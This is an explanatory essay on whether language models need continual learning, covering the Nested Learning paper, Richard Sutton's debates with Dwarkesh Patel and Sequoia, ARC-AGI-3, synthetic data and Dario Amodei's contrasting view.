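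*Nested Learning*, a December 2025 paper by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, tries to fill the gap between context and weights. In an ordinary language model, the information that attention draws on changes with every token, the weights never change after training, and nothing changes at a rate in between. The researchers treat a network as a set of learning problems, each with its own update rate, and add memory blocks that cover the range. For example, one block might update after every few dozen tokens, another after every few thousand, and a third after every million. The fast blocks can then follow the current conversation while the slow ones keep what proves useful across many conversations.

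The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle, and it predicted text better than standard transformers of the same size, though they only tested versions with at most 1.3 billion weights. Text prediction also tests lasting memory only indirectly. A direct test would have the model do a job for several months and check whether it improves without forgetting its other skills.

### Must learning change the weights?

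Sutton does not consider large language models a good example of his bitter lesson, though many developers cite it as a reason to train larger ones. The best-known statement of this position is his September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. His main objection was that language models learn to imitate what a person would say in a given situation, whereas animals learn what will happen if they act in a certain way. A system that learns from experience can check its predictions against events and keep correcting them, but a model that predicts text gets no feedback on whether its output was right, because its training gives it no goal beyond the text.

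Patel replied that imitation provides a good starting point for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning can only reward a right answer if the model sometimes produces one, and a model that knows nothing almost never solves a hard problem by chance. A model trained on text succeeds often enough for rewards to improve it. Patel gave the example of models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and thought they did have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that such models can have a goal but considered mathematics a special case, because the consequences of a mathematical assumption can be computed, whereas those of an action in the physical world have to be learned.

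Sutton also said that a language model does not adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that it does adjust, within its context, as when a model notices that its approach to a problem is wrong and starts again with another.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out six months later, consists of games with hidden rules. A model cannot score nearly 100% on them unless it changes what it does next in response to unexpected results. With Schema, the model also writes down what it predicts each action will do and corrects the prediction when it is wrong. Sutton's statement therefore no longer describes how the best models behave within a context. However, the games are tiny and obey fixed rules, so they are closer to mathematics than to the physical world Sutton had in mind.

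Algorithm distillation also weakens the contrast between imitation and experience. The transformer was trained only to imitate, but the agents it imitated were learning, and it became able to learn from its own rewards. Human text records people learning too, for example in corrected proofs and discussions of failed repairs. These records are far less complete than the ones in that experiment, so it is uncertain how much of a language model's ability to learn from mistakes comes from them. Reinforcement learning after pretraining probably contributes a good deal.

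In the Sequoia interview, Sutton rejected the idea that adaptation within a context is enough. When interviewer Sonya Huang suggested that assistants remember things about their users and do some in-context learning, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Creating a large language model forms a huge number of new concepts, and in Sutton's view, a system that stops forming them after training has stopped learning in the sense that matters.

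This argument is stronger than a dispute over the word "learning". The circuits that attach "foo" to praise or add 1 to a sum rely on concepts and operations that pretraining already put in the weights. If all in-context learning works this way, a model could keep recombining its concepts forever and still lack one that a new field requires. GPT-6 Astra's invented shorthand suggests that models can build some new concepts in writing, but nobody has measured how far this goes.

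Sutton and Javed support their position with the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, so the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They apply the same reasoning to synthetic data, which Sutton called "a big mistake". Javed argued that human experts have to decide which synthetic data are good, so their expertise limits the method. TabPFN's synthetic training data did require such decisions, but the network still beat hand-designed algorithms on real tables, so synthetic data can evidently be useful well before it reaches that limit.

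Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view, that pretraining and in-context learning may be enough. The best argument for this is that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Pretraining is slow but very broad, so a model starts a new job already knowing most of what a newcomer would have to study. The context only has to supply what is specific to the job, and for much office work that might fit in a million tokens. If it does, the lack of lasting learning is an inconvenience that better notes and longer contexts will gradually reduce.

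But expertise may not divide so neatly. A good editor or engineer has been shaped by thousands of small corrections, most of which they could not list. These would be hard to write down as notes, and a full record of them would take up a lot of context. A comment on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* partly answers this by arguing that the language model does not have to learn continually as long as the system around it does. For example, a company could collect its model's experience during the day and train a new version on it at night. Such a system would satisfy most users, but it would learn by changing the model's weights, which concedes part of Sutton's argument.

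### Is text a detour?

The two sides are closer on the bitter lesson than they sounded in the interview. Sutton told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, and also of putting in a lot of human knowledge. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They improved enormously with computation, but the internet is finite, and Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

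Patel objected that almost everyone expects experience to supply most future training, and asked why that training could not begin from a language model. Sutton agreed that nothing forbids this in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and methods that scale better then overtake them. This is an argument from history, and its strength depends on whether language models resemble the earlier hand-built chess and speech systems. Those systems contained rules that people had written, which more computation could not improve, whereas a language model's weights all come from training, and further training can change any of them.

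About a week later, after further thought, Patel restated Sutton's case in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025; Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). In this summary, Sutton criticises language models for relying on human data, for not learning continually, and for wasting computation, since a model with fixed weights uses computation in every conversation without permanently learning from any of them. Patel accepted some of these criticisms but argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other, because predicting the next token can be seen as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes.

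That comparison is only partly right. In both cases, feedback changes the weights, but in pretraining the next token comes from a fixed text. The model's predictions therefore don't influence what comes next, and Sutton considered that influence an essential feature of experience.

Patel also compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Human text may similarly run out after it has served its purpose. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that language models would reach human-level general intelligence first, and that the systems they then build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. If so, both men's favoured methods would work, and Sutton's main mistake would be calling language models the wrong place to start.
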